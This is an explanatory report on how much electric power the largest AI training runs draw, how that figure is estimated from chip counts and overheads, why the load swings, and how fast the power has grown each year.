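# The electric power used by the largest AI training runs and how fast it is growing

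## What a training run is and what its power measures

An artificial intelligence (AI) model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large models have billions or trillions of them. Training means finding good values for the weights, and a training run is one continuous effort to train one model on a set of chips, from the first update of the weights to the finished version. The largest runs last months and can fill a large data centre, so their electricity supply has become a concern for power companies as well as AI developers.

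The power used by the largest AI training run at any given time has about doubled each year, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by EPRI (the US electricity industry's research institute) and the research group Epoch AI. If that growth continues, the study estimates that a single run could need 4 to 16 gigawatts (billions of watts) by 2030.

### Many chips in step

AI chips are processors built for work such as training AI models, mainly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

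Training proceeds in steps. In the simplest arrangement, each chip runs the model on its own portion of the training data, measures the error and works out which way each weight should move to reduce it. The chips then exchange these corrections over a fast network, combine them and update the weights. The next step can't begin until they finish, so the slowest chip sets the pace for all the others. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect at a Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. When a power limit slows a single GPU, the power draw of the rest of the job also falls, because the other chips sit idle until it finishes.

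A training run has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, images or other data. A language model essentially learns to predict the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good attempts. The score may come from human judgement or from an automatic check of, for example, a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

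Until recently, pretraining took most of the computation. The best share for reinforcement learning may grow as models get larger. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that it rose from about 20 percent of the total to about 28 percent as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not hold for models a thousand times larger. Pretraining is still the most important stage for peak power. Ardestani and colleagues planned Meta's site around it because it puts the most chips on one job.

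Developers keep enlarging their training runs because larger runs have kept producing better models. Performance has improved with training computation along a remarkably regular curve over many orders of magnitude, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. More computation allows a larger model and more data, and extra reinforcement learning has improved reasoning in a similar way. EPRI leaves open whether the improvement will continue to justify its cost. Its study focuses on frontier models, the models with the most training computation at the time of their release. EPRI uses the top 10 for its long history of power demand and the top 5 for its forecast.

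### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, which electricity companies measure in watt-hours. A training run that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) for 100 days uses 100 MW × 100 days × 24 hours per day = 240,000 megawatt-hours, or 240 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the developer does the same computation on half as many chips over 200 days, the run still uses 240 GWh but draws only 50 MW.

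Even a good estimate of a training run's energy can leave its average power uncertain by a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 GWh of electricity and 246 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour's work by one H100, Nvidia's leading chip of the preceding years. That much work would take about 102 days at an average of 126 MW on 100,000 chips, or 51 days at 252 MW on 200,000 chips. xAI expanded its site in Memphis, Tennessee, from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in the first half of 2025, and EPRI could not establish how many of them were online for Grok 4.

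In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts the average American household's electricity use at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady draw of 1.2 kilowatts. At that rate, one megawatt (MW) would supply about 830 households, 100 MW about 83,000, and one gigawatt (GW) about 830,000. Seattle's peak demand is roughly 1.7 GW, and the largest power plant in the United States can generate around 7 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, drew about 110 MW.

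### Computation and efficiency

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use to store decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 for recent frontier models, and calculates that everyone on Earth, each doing one operation per second, would need some 400 million years to do that many.

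FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed, whereas FLOP measures an amount of work. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which each occupy 16 binary digits. Shorter number formats are less precise but run faster. No run achieves the theoretical speed, because chips spend part of their time moving data and waiting for one another. The share of that speed a run achieves is its utilisation, and EPRI gives 30 to 40 percent as typical. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a markedly lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

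Energy efficiency, the number of FLOP per joule, links the computation to the electricity. A joule is one watt for one second, so FLOP per joule equals FLOP/s per watt. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a theoretical efficiency of about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

### From the chip to the grid connection

A chip's rated power is the maker's figure for what it draws under sustained load. Makers call it thermal design power (TDP) because it is defined as the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove. The chip's peak consumption can exceed it. Operators can also hold a chip below its rating. The GB200 chips at Meta's site can take up to 1,200 watts each, but Ardestani and colleagues planned for 960 and later settled on 1,020 after measuring what the racks drew. In their simulations, cutting a chip's power by a sixth, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, reduced its performance by 5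 percent. The same supply could then power more chips, so the site as a whole did more work.

IT power covers the chips and other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. Facility power also includes the building's cooling and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which EPRI puts at 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centres. Meta's planners assigned 2.7 MW of each 3 MW switchboard to IT equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling and other mechanical systems, which implies a PUE of about 1.11. In summer, however, the cooling briefly needed more than its allotment.

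The larger overhead is inside the IT equipment. EPRI estimates that a server draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, so an H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1,500 watts of data centre capacity. A figure for a run's power that counts only the chips will be less than half of one that counts the whole facility.

The invented run's 100 MW would power about 67,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each. At 35 percent utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is the size of a real frontier run. Each joule that enters the site would yield about 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the figure implied by the chip's specifications. Imperfect utilisation and the overheads account for the whole gap.

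### Capacity, peak draw and average draw

Capacity is the power a site can supply. Peak draw is the most power a run takes at any moment, and average draw is the mean over the whole run. The three differ because training proceeds in steps, so a run can't draw a site's full capacity continuously. According to *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026), chips run near their rated power while they compute and draw much less while they exchange results.

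Since all the chips do this together, the swings add up. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster may shed 80 to 95 percent of its load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small unrelated jobs, so its draw changes over minutes or hours. Rapid swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so Meta's engineers fill the gaps with dummy calculations that can draw close to 800 watts per chip. These steady the load but use electricity without contributing to training.

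The measured peak also depends on the period over which power is averaged. Because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads, the software that enforces Meta's power limits acts on seven-second averages and ignores briefer spikes.

Most published power figures for the largest runs, including EPRI's, are capacities or estimated peaks, and few are metered measurements. Multiplying such a figure by the length of the run does not give the energy used. EPRI's calculations for AI data centres in general assume that average draw is 70 percent of capacity. On that assumption, a 100 MW site would use 168 GWh in 100 days, compared with 240 GWh at full capacity.

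### The final run, experiments and serving users

Before the final run that produces a released model, the developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 percent over slightly later periods. These figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the actual computation because experiments tend to keep chips less busy.

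Inference is the work of answering users once the model is finished. By Ostrovsky's figure, one reply takes about 10^14 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as a trillion replies. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and they would reach that total after a thousand replies each.

One training run uses little power compared with all this activity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the total capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and a 100 MW run is a third of one percent of that. Training runs are worth studying separately because their power demand is concentrated. A company can answer its users from many sites, wherever power is available, but the chips in a training run must exchange results at every step, so they have usually shared one site and one grid connection. The Memphis data centre where xAI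 trained Grok 3 had a capacity of around 150 MW, which EPRI says was 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand.

The power of a data centre and the power of a run are different quantities. A run may occupy only part of a site, and when it ends the owner puts the chips to other work because they cost too much to leave idle. A run can also span several sites. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. Splitting a run this way reduces the load on each grid connection, but the sites all need power at the same time, and *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that their loads would rise and fall together.

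## Estimating a run's power from its chips

With few metered figures to go on, analysts start from the number of chips, which developers sometimes disclose, and work outwards to the grid connection. The standard estimate is:

peak facility power = number of chips × rated chip power × server and network overhead × PUE

A further factor of about 3/4 turns the peak into an average draw.

Peak power is easier to estimate than training compute because the calculation doesn't require the run's length or utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives training compute estimates a margin of error that ranges from a factor of 3 either way, where the developer has published the details, to a factor of 31, where the estimate is mostly guesswork. The larger margin applies to OpenAI's GPT-4, because its chips and training time are known only from secondhand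 reports. If the number of chips is right, an estimate of peak power should be much more accurate than the compute estimate. Epoch AI leaves the power field blank when the type and number of chips are unknown.

### Where the factors come from

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Mytton warns in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* that people commonly mistake this rating for the actual draw, which rarely gets that high. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's data centre chips can exceed their rating for only about 50 milliseconds at a time and must keep to it over a full second. The rating is therefore a fair estimate of a chip's maximum sustained draw, but too high an estimate of its average draw.

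The overhead for servers comes from Nvidia's specifications. A standard H100 server holds eight chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1,275 watts per chip, or 1.82 times the chip's own rating. Epoch AI applies this ratio to every multi-chip run in its database, whichever chips the developer used. This seems to introduce little error on average, since the mean overhead across the hardware behind the database's models was 1.79 in May 2025.

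The 10.2 kilowatts leave out the switches that connect servers and the machines that manage the cluster. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its separate database of data centres, adds 14 percent for these. This brings an H100 to about 1,450 watts, close to the 1,500 watts that EPRI gives for a chip in a large cluster. It isn't clear whether EPRI's figure includes cooling, because EPRI describes it as server-level overhead but checks it against the 150 MW capacity of xAI's Memphis data centre, which also has to cover cooling.

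Epoch AI uses several values for PUE. In its database of models, it assumes 1.08 for 2025, a figure taken from Google's disclosures. The documentation for its list of computing clusters, also titled *Estimation*, starts from the 1.14 that a US government report gave for specialised AI data centres in 2023. In its database of data centres, Epoch assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

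Some of this disagreement is about what PUE means. The usual figure is an average over a year. Peak PUE is a ratio of capacities, and it is higher because the cooling must cope with the hottest days. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for companies like Google. Estimates of peak power should use the peak value, and estimates of energy should use the average. The database of models uses an average, so its figures probably understate peak power slightly.

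These choices matter more than they might seem to. The table applies Epoch AI's various factors to the same 100,000 H100s.

| Where the factors come from | Server and network overhead | PUE | Total multiple of rated power | Peak facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of models | 1.82 | 1.08 | 1.97 | 138 MW |
| List of computing clusters | 1.82 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 145 MW |
| Estimate for Grok 4 | 2.03 | 1.2 | 2.44 | 171 MW |
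| Database of data centres, largest cloud companies | 2.07 | 1.2 | 2.49 | 174 MW |
| Database of data centres, other owners | 2.07 | 1.4 | 2.90 | 203 MW |

The highest estimate is almost one and a half times the lowest, although the chips are identical and one organisation chose all the factors. Anyone comparing two runs should at least check that both figures use the same overheads.

### From peak to average

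The factor of 3/4 has the least support. Epoch AI describes it as typical of the power draw measured during training, and it is close to the 70 percent that EPRI assumes.

Detailed public power measurements tend to come from systems much smaller than those used for frontier runs. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) began with readings from one eight-chip server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. A run on 100,000 chips would need 12,500 such servers. A single server never waits for others, so its power draw may not represent large-scale training. The study therefore added readings from multi-server training that the company Sustainable Metal Cloud had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

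A chip can average 75 percent of its peak power while achieving only 30 to 40 percent of its theoretical speed, because it still draws a lot of power when it is moving data or working through a less efficient calculation. EPRI therefore expects that better utilisation would raise a run's power only slightly.

### The share that reaches the GPUs

Epoch AI has used the same chain of factors to estimate that GPUs take about 40 percent of an AI data centre's power. The calculation uses specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems, the generation after the H100. A GB200 server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, the equipment outside the servers adds 14 percent, and a peak PUE of 1.4 covers cooling and electrical losses. Multiplied together, these factors put the data centre's total power at 2.44 times that of its GPUs.

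So if such a data centre takes 100 MW from the grid, about 41 MW goes to the GPUs, 22 MW to the rest of the servers and 9 MW to switches and other shared computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take the remaining 28 or 29 MW.

The result depends heavily on the PUE. Epoch AI chose 1.4 by averaging 1.44, from a survey of data centres above 30 MW, and 1.35, from an industry estimate for AI sites. With the 1.2 it assumes for the largest cloud companies, the GPUs' share would rise to 48 percent. Epoch AI also notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two. The 40 percent figure best describes a typical leased building on its busiest day.

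### Grok 3: three figures for one run

xAI switched on its Colossus cluster in Memphis over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, with 100,000 H100s, Fortune (2024) reported. The chips' ratings add up to 70 MW. Epoch AI's factors for the later Grok 4 raise this to 142 MW with servers and networking (× 2.03) and to 171 MW with cooling and losses (× 1.2). Three quarters of that is an average of 128 MW.

The estimated peak is 14 percent above the site's reported capacity of about 150 MW, though the estimated average of 128 MW is within it. Either the real overheads were lower than Epoch AI assumed, or the equipment never reached its maximum ratings all at once. The site also had Tesla Megapack batteries to absorb surges, according to R&D World, and these can keep the peak at the grid connection below the peak at the chips.

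Epoch AI's database gives a third figure for Grok 3, 110 MW. Its documentation explains part of the difference. At 700 watts, with an overhead factor of 1.82 and a PUE of 1.08, each H100 needs 1,376 watts, so 100,000 of them would need 138 MW. A total of 110 MW corresponds to about 80,000 chips. Rounding can't account for the gap, since any total that rounds to 110 MW corresponds to between 76,000 and 84,000 chips.

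The evidence for 100,000 chips is good but partly circumstantial. EPRI states that xAI used at least that many. Shortly before Grok 3's release, Shilov, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, reported that xAI would expand Colossus to 200,000 chips for the next model, which implies that Grok 3 used the original cluster.

The amount of computation doesn't show whether Grok 3 was trained on 80,000 or 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 35 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, that would take about 145 days on 80,000 chips or 116 days on 100,000. Either would fit in the 24 weeks between Colossus starting up and Grok 3's release. If the run used all 100,000 chips, a peak of 140 to 150 MW would be consistent with both the lower set of overheads and the site's capacity.

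EPRI's forecast lists Grok 3's training run at 150 MW, more than a third above the figure in the database, even though Epoch AI worked on both. The forecast lists GPT-4's at 22 MW, compared with 19 MW in the database.

A few other entries in the database may be unreliable. For example, it lists a small version of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia language model from 2019, at 570 watts and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A single V100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, would have needed about nine years to do that much computation at 30 percent utilisation. The entry's chip count is almost certainly wrong.

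Other entries pair the power of one run with the computation of another. Google's PaLM is listed at 2 MW and Flan-PaLM, a fine-tuned version of it, at 0.17 MW, yet both are listed at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI includes PaLM's training in Flan-PaLM's computation, but the power figure presumably covers only the chips used for fine-tuning.

### Grok 4: from chip-hours to energy

For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from chip-hours instead of a number of chips, so its calculation gives energy rather than power. It assumed 246 million H100-hours, for which the chips alone would use 172 GWh at 0.7 kilowatts each. Servers and networking raise this to 350 GWh, and cooling and losses raise it to 420 GWh. These totals assume that everything runs at peak power throughout. At three quarters of peak, the total is 315 GWh, and the small difference from Epoch AI's published figure of 310 GWh could be due to rounding.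 The run therefore drew an average of about 1,260 watts per chip at the grid connection, with a peak of about 1,700.

Here too, the total depends on the overheads. With those from the database of models and the same factor of 3/4, it would be about 254 GWh.

The chip-hours are probably the larger source of error. Epoch AI estimated them from what it knew of Grok 3's training and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, so a mistake about Grok 3 would carry over to Grok 4. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, which makes the estimate significantly uncertain.

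### Why the load swings

The power drawn by a run that averages 128 MW can move far from that figure, because the load drops each time the chips stop calculating to exchange results. The chips also pause when the system saves a copy of the model, which developers do regularly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails.

Choukse and colleagues, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, recorded these swings in a large production job on H100 servers. A chip's draw can fall almost to its idle level during the exchange. The cycle can take from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. A single data centre's load can swing by tens of megawatts, and the engineers expect swings of hundreds of megawatts as jobs grow. The 100,000 H100s in the Grok 3 example have a combined rating of 70 MW, so one would expect a drop of tens of megawatts when they all pause.

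Power stations can't follow changes this fast. According to Nvidia, generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand. The grid can absorb a single moderate jump, but jumps repeated regularly are more dangerous, because at the right frequency they can build up an oscillation, just as small pushes build up a swing's motion.

Most of the power variation that Choukse and colleagues measured was between 0.2 hertz (one cycle every five seconds) and 3 hertz. Long transmission lines tend to oscillate below 1 hertz, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 hertz. The shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies starting at about 7 hertz, and sustained vibration at those frequencies can crack them. The main power swings from training are slower than that, but abrupt changes in load also contain weaker components at higher frequencies.

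The engineers compare the risk to an incident in January 2019, when an unstable gas-fired generating unit in Florida started an oscillation with a driving force of about 200 MW. It stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. That event caused no serious disruption, but the synchronised part of a very large training job could be bigger than 200 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) warn in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* that the worst case at gigawatt sites is a blackout affecting millions of Americans. Neither they nor Choukse and colleagues describe a blackout that AI training has caused.

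Utilities respond by limiting how a data centre's load can vary. They may cap how fast the load rises or falls, in megawatts per second, and how far it fluctuates from moment to moment. They may also restrict how much of the fluctuation falls within a sensitive frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 hertz.

### Filler work, power floors and batteries

The quickest remedy is filler work, like the dummy calculations at Meta's site. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU, starts matrix multiplications as soon as activity drops, and stops them when the real work resumes. Firefly could hold a chip's power at up to 100 percent of its rating and slowed training by less than 5 percent.

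Besides wasting energy, the filler requires monitoring the GPUs every millisecond, which occupies many ordinary processor cores. It also shares part of the GPU's software environment with the training job, so a fault in one can crash the other. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which the company chose partly because it could be installed quickly on existing machines.

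Nvidia has built a second remedy into the GB200. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns extra power whenever its draw would otherwise fall below that level. Other settings control how fast the power can rise or fall, and how long the chip stays at the minimum after work stops. The engineers tested this on GB200s with an artificial load that switched between high and low power. They then simulated a minimum of 90 percent of rated power on the load they had recorded from H100 servers, and the smoothing increased energy use by 10.5 percent.

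That result provides a rough check on the factor of 3/4. With the minimum, the chips must have averaged at least 90 percent of their rating. If the extra 10.5 percent refers to the chips' own energy, they averaged at least 81 percent without the minimum. This is somewhat above 3/4, but it comes from a single recording. The result also suggests that the factor is too low for runs that use such smoothing. Adding 10.5 percent to the 128 MW in the Grok 3 example would give an average of about 141 MW.

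The wasted electricity costs little compared with the whole run. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million and assumes electricity prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the run's 310 GWh would cost $25 million to $62 million, and another 10.5 percent would add at most $6.5 million. Slowing the whole run by 5 percent would tie up the chips for longer and could cost around $25 million. A developer should therefore prefer wasting electricity to delaying the training.

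The power floor can't meet every utility's requirements. The GB200's minimum can't be set above 90 percent of rated power, and its brief overshoots reach at least 110 percent, so its power can vary by at least 20 percent of the rated level. If a utility lets a 100 MW job vary by only 10 MW, the floor isn't enough on its own. The feature also wears out with use, and it is unclear how quickly. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically serves. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and doesn't consider the feature a practical long-term solution. Nvidia engineers helped write the first assessment, and Oracle gave the second while explaining why it had chosen a different approach.

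Batteries or capacitors avoid the waste by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they calculate, which lowers the peaks and fills the gaps. Choukse and colleagues would put them in each server rack, close to the source of the swings, to shield the equipment upstream as well. However, they are expensive and would have to be very large to cover the start and end of a job, when the whole load appears or disappears. The engineers therefore recommend rack storage for the rapid cycles and the GPU's own controls for starting and stopping, with larger batteries for the whole site as jobs grow. As a last resort, a monitoring system would detect power swings at dangerous frequencies and slow the chips down or disconnect some of them.

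The GB300, Nvidia's successor to the GB200, already combines several of these methods. Nvidia says it caps power, stores energy in the rack and deliberately burns power in the GPUs.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning draws power in a different pattern from the training that Choukse and colleagues recorded. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that generating attempts at a task resembles answering users, which does not create the same repeated fluctuations across a facility.

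The load should therefore be smoother while the model generates its attempts. Swings should return when the chips update the weights, and the load may also change more slowly as the run alternates between the two activities. Average power may be lower if chips wait for the longest attempts to finish. These expectations are inferred from how the work is organised and how other workloads behave, so the factor of 3/4 is less certain for a run with a large share of reinforcement learning.

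### Which quantity a published figure uses

Reports often give a figure for "power" without saying which kind. Epoch AI, for example, lists Colossus at 280 MW after its expansion, which is the estimated peak for the whole cluster of about 200,000 chips, or 1,400 watts per chip. Its database also lists 110 MW for Grok 3, but that figure is for one training run and implies only 80,000 chips. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that xAI's training power grew two and a half times.

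Company totals are even harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.6 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* concludes that these figures most likely refer to peak IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the 1.9 GW would correspond to about 2.3 GW of facility power, covering all the company's research and services.

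| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 700 W for an H100 | Rated chip power |
| 1,275 W for an H100 in a server | Maximum server power divided by eight chips |
| 40 percent for GPUs | Share of peak facility power |
| 110 MW for Grok 3 | Estimated peak facility power of one run |
| 150 MW for Colossus in 2024 | Capacity of the site |
| 280 MW for Colossus after expansion | Estimated peak facility power of the whole cluster |
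| 310 GWh for Grok 4 | Energy of one run at its estimated average draw |
| 1.9 GW for OpenAI at the end of 2025 | Most likely the peak IT power of all the data centres it used |

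## How fast the power of the largest runs has grown

Analysts can know the growth rate of power use more accurately than the power figures behind it, because only percentage errors that change over time affect the rate. If every estimate were a third too low, the calculated growth rate would still be correct.

The main estimate comes from Epoch AI, which started with its database of more than 1,000 notable AI models. A model counts as notable if it was state of the art, highly cited, widely used or historically significant. Only 211 had both a release date and a power estimate. From these, Epoch AI kept the models released in 2010 or later that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they came out, which left 45 frontier models over 15 years.

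The next step was a log-linear fit, which is a straight line through the logarithm of power plotted against release date. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line on such a plot:

log₁₀(power) = a + b × year, with a growth factor of 10^b

The power used by the largest training runs grew by an estimated 2.1x a year, doubling every 11 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.9x to 2.2x. Because growth compounds, five years at the low end of that interval would multiply power by 25, and five years at the high end would multiply it by 52.

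### How much the choice of models matters

Epoch AI repeated the fit with stricter and looser definitions of a frontier model.

| Models included | Number of models | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 by training compute | 29 | 2.2x | 1.9x to 2.4x |
| Top 10 | 45 | 2.0x | 1.7x to 2.4x |
| Top 20 | 79 | 2.1x | 1.9x to 2.4x |
| All notable models | 175 | 1.8x | 1.6x to 2.1x |

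The growth rate hardly depends on where the cut-off for the frontier group is set. Growth is slower across all notable models, probably because many researchers still work at a small scale. For example, the database has 17 biology models from 2024 alone whose training drew less than a kilowatt.

The top-10 row doesn't match the headline result, although both use 45 models. Epoch AI gives growth of 2.1x a year with an interval of 1.9x to 2.2x in one place, and 2.0x with an interval of 1.7x to 2.4x in the other, without explaining the difference. The wider interval seems safer to use with so few models. Over five years, it corresponds to an increase of between 14-fold and 80-fold.

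Epoch AI has since added to its data, and the subset that appears to contain the frontier models now has 61 entries. The same kind of fit to these entries gives a growth rate of 2.1x a year, with an interval of 2.0x to 2.3x, so the headline rate still holds.

However, this growth rate is an average over a very long period. The points at either end of the period affect the slope of the fitted line most, and six models from 2011 to 2014 carry about half the weight. Each of the six drew less than 2 kilowatts, which is less than many electric kettles use.

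The estimated growth rate is higher when the fit starts later. It is about 2.5x a year from 2018 onwards, or 2.4x without the Megatron-LM entry whose chip count is almost certainly wrong. From 2020 onwards it is 2.7x a year, with an interval of 2.2x to 3.3x, but that fit uses only 30 models. Growth among frontier models may have sped up, or the few recent models with known hardware may use more power than recent models typically do.

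EPRI's study with Epoch AI gives two historical growth rates. The rate for the top 10 models over the past 15 years is 2.1x, with an interval of 2.0x to 2.3x. The forecast uses 2.2x, the rate for the top 5. According to the appendix, the fit for that rate uses models going back to 2012, although the summary describes it as the growth observed from 2018 to 2025. Only the chart starts in 2018. The difference between 2.1x and 2.2x therefore comes from the choice of models and is well within the uncertainty of either figure.

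### The runs themselves

The table shows some of the best-known runs in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.8 MW |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 MW |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 19 MW |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 18 MW |
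| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 110 MW |

Power follows training compute only loosely. PaLM took eight times as much computation as GPT-3 but drew less than half the power. GPT-3 seems to have been a short run on a lot of hardware. The database lists single-chip runs from those years at roughly 480 to 570 watts, so GPT-3's 4.8 MW implies 8,000 to 10,000 chips. If those were V100s at 30 percent utilisation, the run would have taken 9 to 11 days.

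The highest figure also rises in jumps. No model exceeded GPT-3's 4.8 MW until GPT-4 drew four times as much almost three years later. The maximum then barely changed for 16 months. Grok 3 came out seven months after Llama 3.1 405B and drew five times as much power. One would expect jumps if a developer occasionally builds a much larger cluster and then trains several models on it.

As a result, almost any growth rate is available to someone who picks two runs.

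| First run | Last run | Years between | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image-recognition network from 2011 (1.9 kW) | Grok 3 | 13.6 | 2.2x |
| AlphaZero, 2017 (2.7 MW) | Grok 3 | 7.2 | 1.7x |
| GPT-3 | Grok 3 | 4.7 | 1.9x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 | 1.9 | 2.5x |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4 | 1.1x |

Which runs count as the largest depends on whether they are ranked by power or by training compute. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had the highest power figure in the database until GPT-3, but its training compute was too small to put it in the frontier group, so the regression does not include it.

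The growth rate also depends on which power estimates are used for individual runs. EPRI's estimates are higher, at 22 MW for GPT-4 and 150 MW for Grok 3, and using them raises the growth between the two from 2.5x to 2.7x a year. Using 150 MW for Grok 3 also raises the growth since GPT-3 from 1.9x to 2.1x a year.

### The typical frontier run and the largest one

The regression describes growth across the whole frontier group, and the largest run at any time draws far more power than the trend line predicts. When Grok 3 came out, the line through the 61 models was at about 13 MW, about an eighth of Grok 3's 110 MW. GPT-4 drew about six times the trend value at its release, and GPT-3 drew about 13 times the trend value at its release.

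If the largest run stays a fixed multiple above the line, it grows at the same rate as the group. The three multiples, 13, 6 and 8, are of the same order. But GPT-3 was so far ahead of its contemporaries that growth measured from it is only 1.9x, compared with 2.7x for the rest of the group. There are too few record-setting runs to tell whether the gap between the largest run and the group is narrowing.

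EPRI considered fitting a line to the largest runs alone but rejected this because there would be far fewer data points. Instead, it fits the line to the top 5 and then raises it by 0.84 times the standard deviation of the models' scatter around it. In a normal distribution, one value in five lies above that level. With scatter like that of the 61 models, the adjustment would multiply the line by about 2.7. It doesn't change the slope, so the growth rate stays at 2.2x.

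The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025, only a little over half of the 150 MW that EPRI gives for Grok 3. Elsewhere in the study, EPRI describes its starting point as around 100 MW. At 2.2x a year, growing from 80 to 150 MW takes about ten months. EPRI replies that the slope matters more than any single run if exponential growth continues. That is fair for a forecast several years out, but the raised line is a poor guide to the largest run in any particular year.

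### A second series: AI supercomputers

Another way to measure growth is to look at the machines used for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems that started work between 2019 and early 2025. Each stood on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the computing performance of the leading system at the time. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's top 10 for 16-bit performance when they first came into operation, the power required grew by 2.0x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.6x to 2.2x.

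Epoch AI later fitted a trend to 60 leading systems from the same dataset and found growth of 1.9x, with an interval of 1.7x to 2.1x. These rates are slightly below those for training runs, though the intervals overlap.

The early machines may explain part of the difference. In January 2019, the leading system that needed the most power was Summit, a 13 MW US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used mostly for scientific research. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, at about 300 MW, an increase of only 1.7x a year. Machines like Summit were already large before companies began to train models at a similar scale, so including them raises the start of the series and lowers its growth rate. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew by 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for those owned by governments and universities.

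Training runs may also have taken up a growing share of the largest machines. The same researchers estimated that the performance needed by the largest runs grew by 3.4x a year, while the performance of the leading company systems grew by 3.0x. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18) and could easily be chance. If it is real, and energy efficiency improved equally for both, the power of the largest runs would have grown by about 2.3x a year instead of 2.0x.

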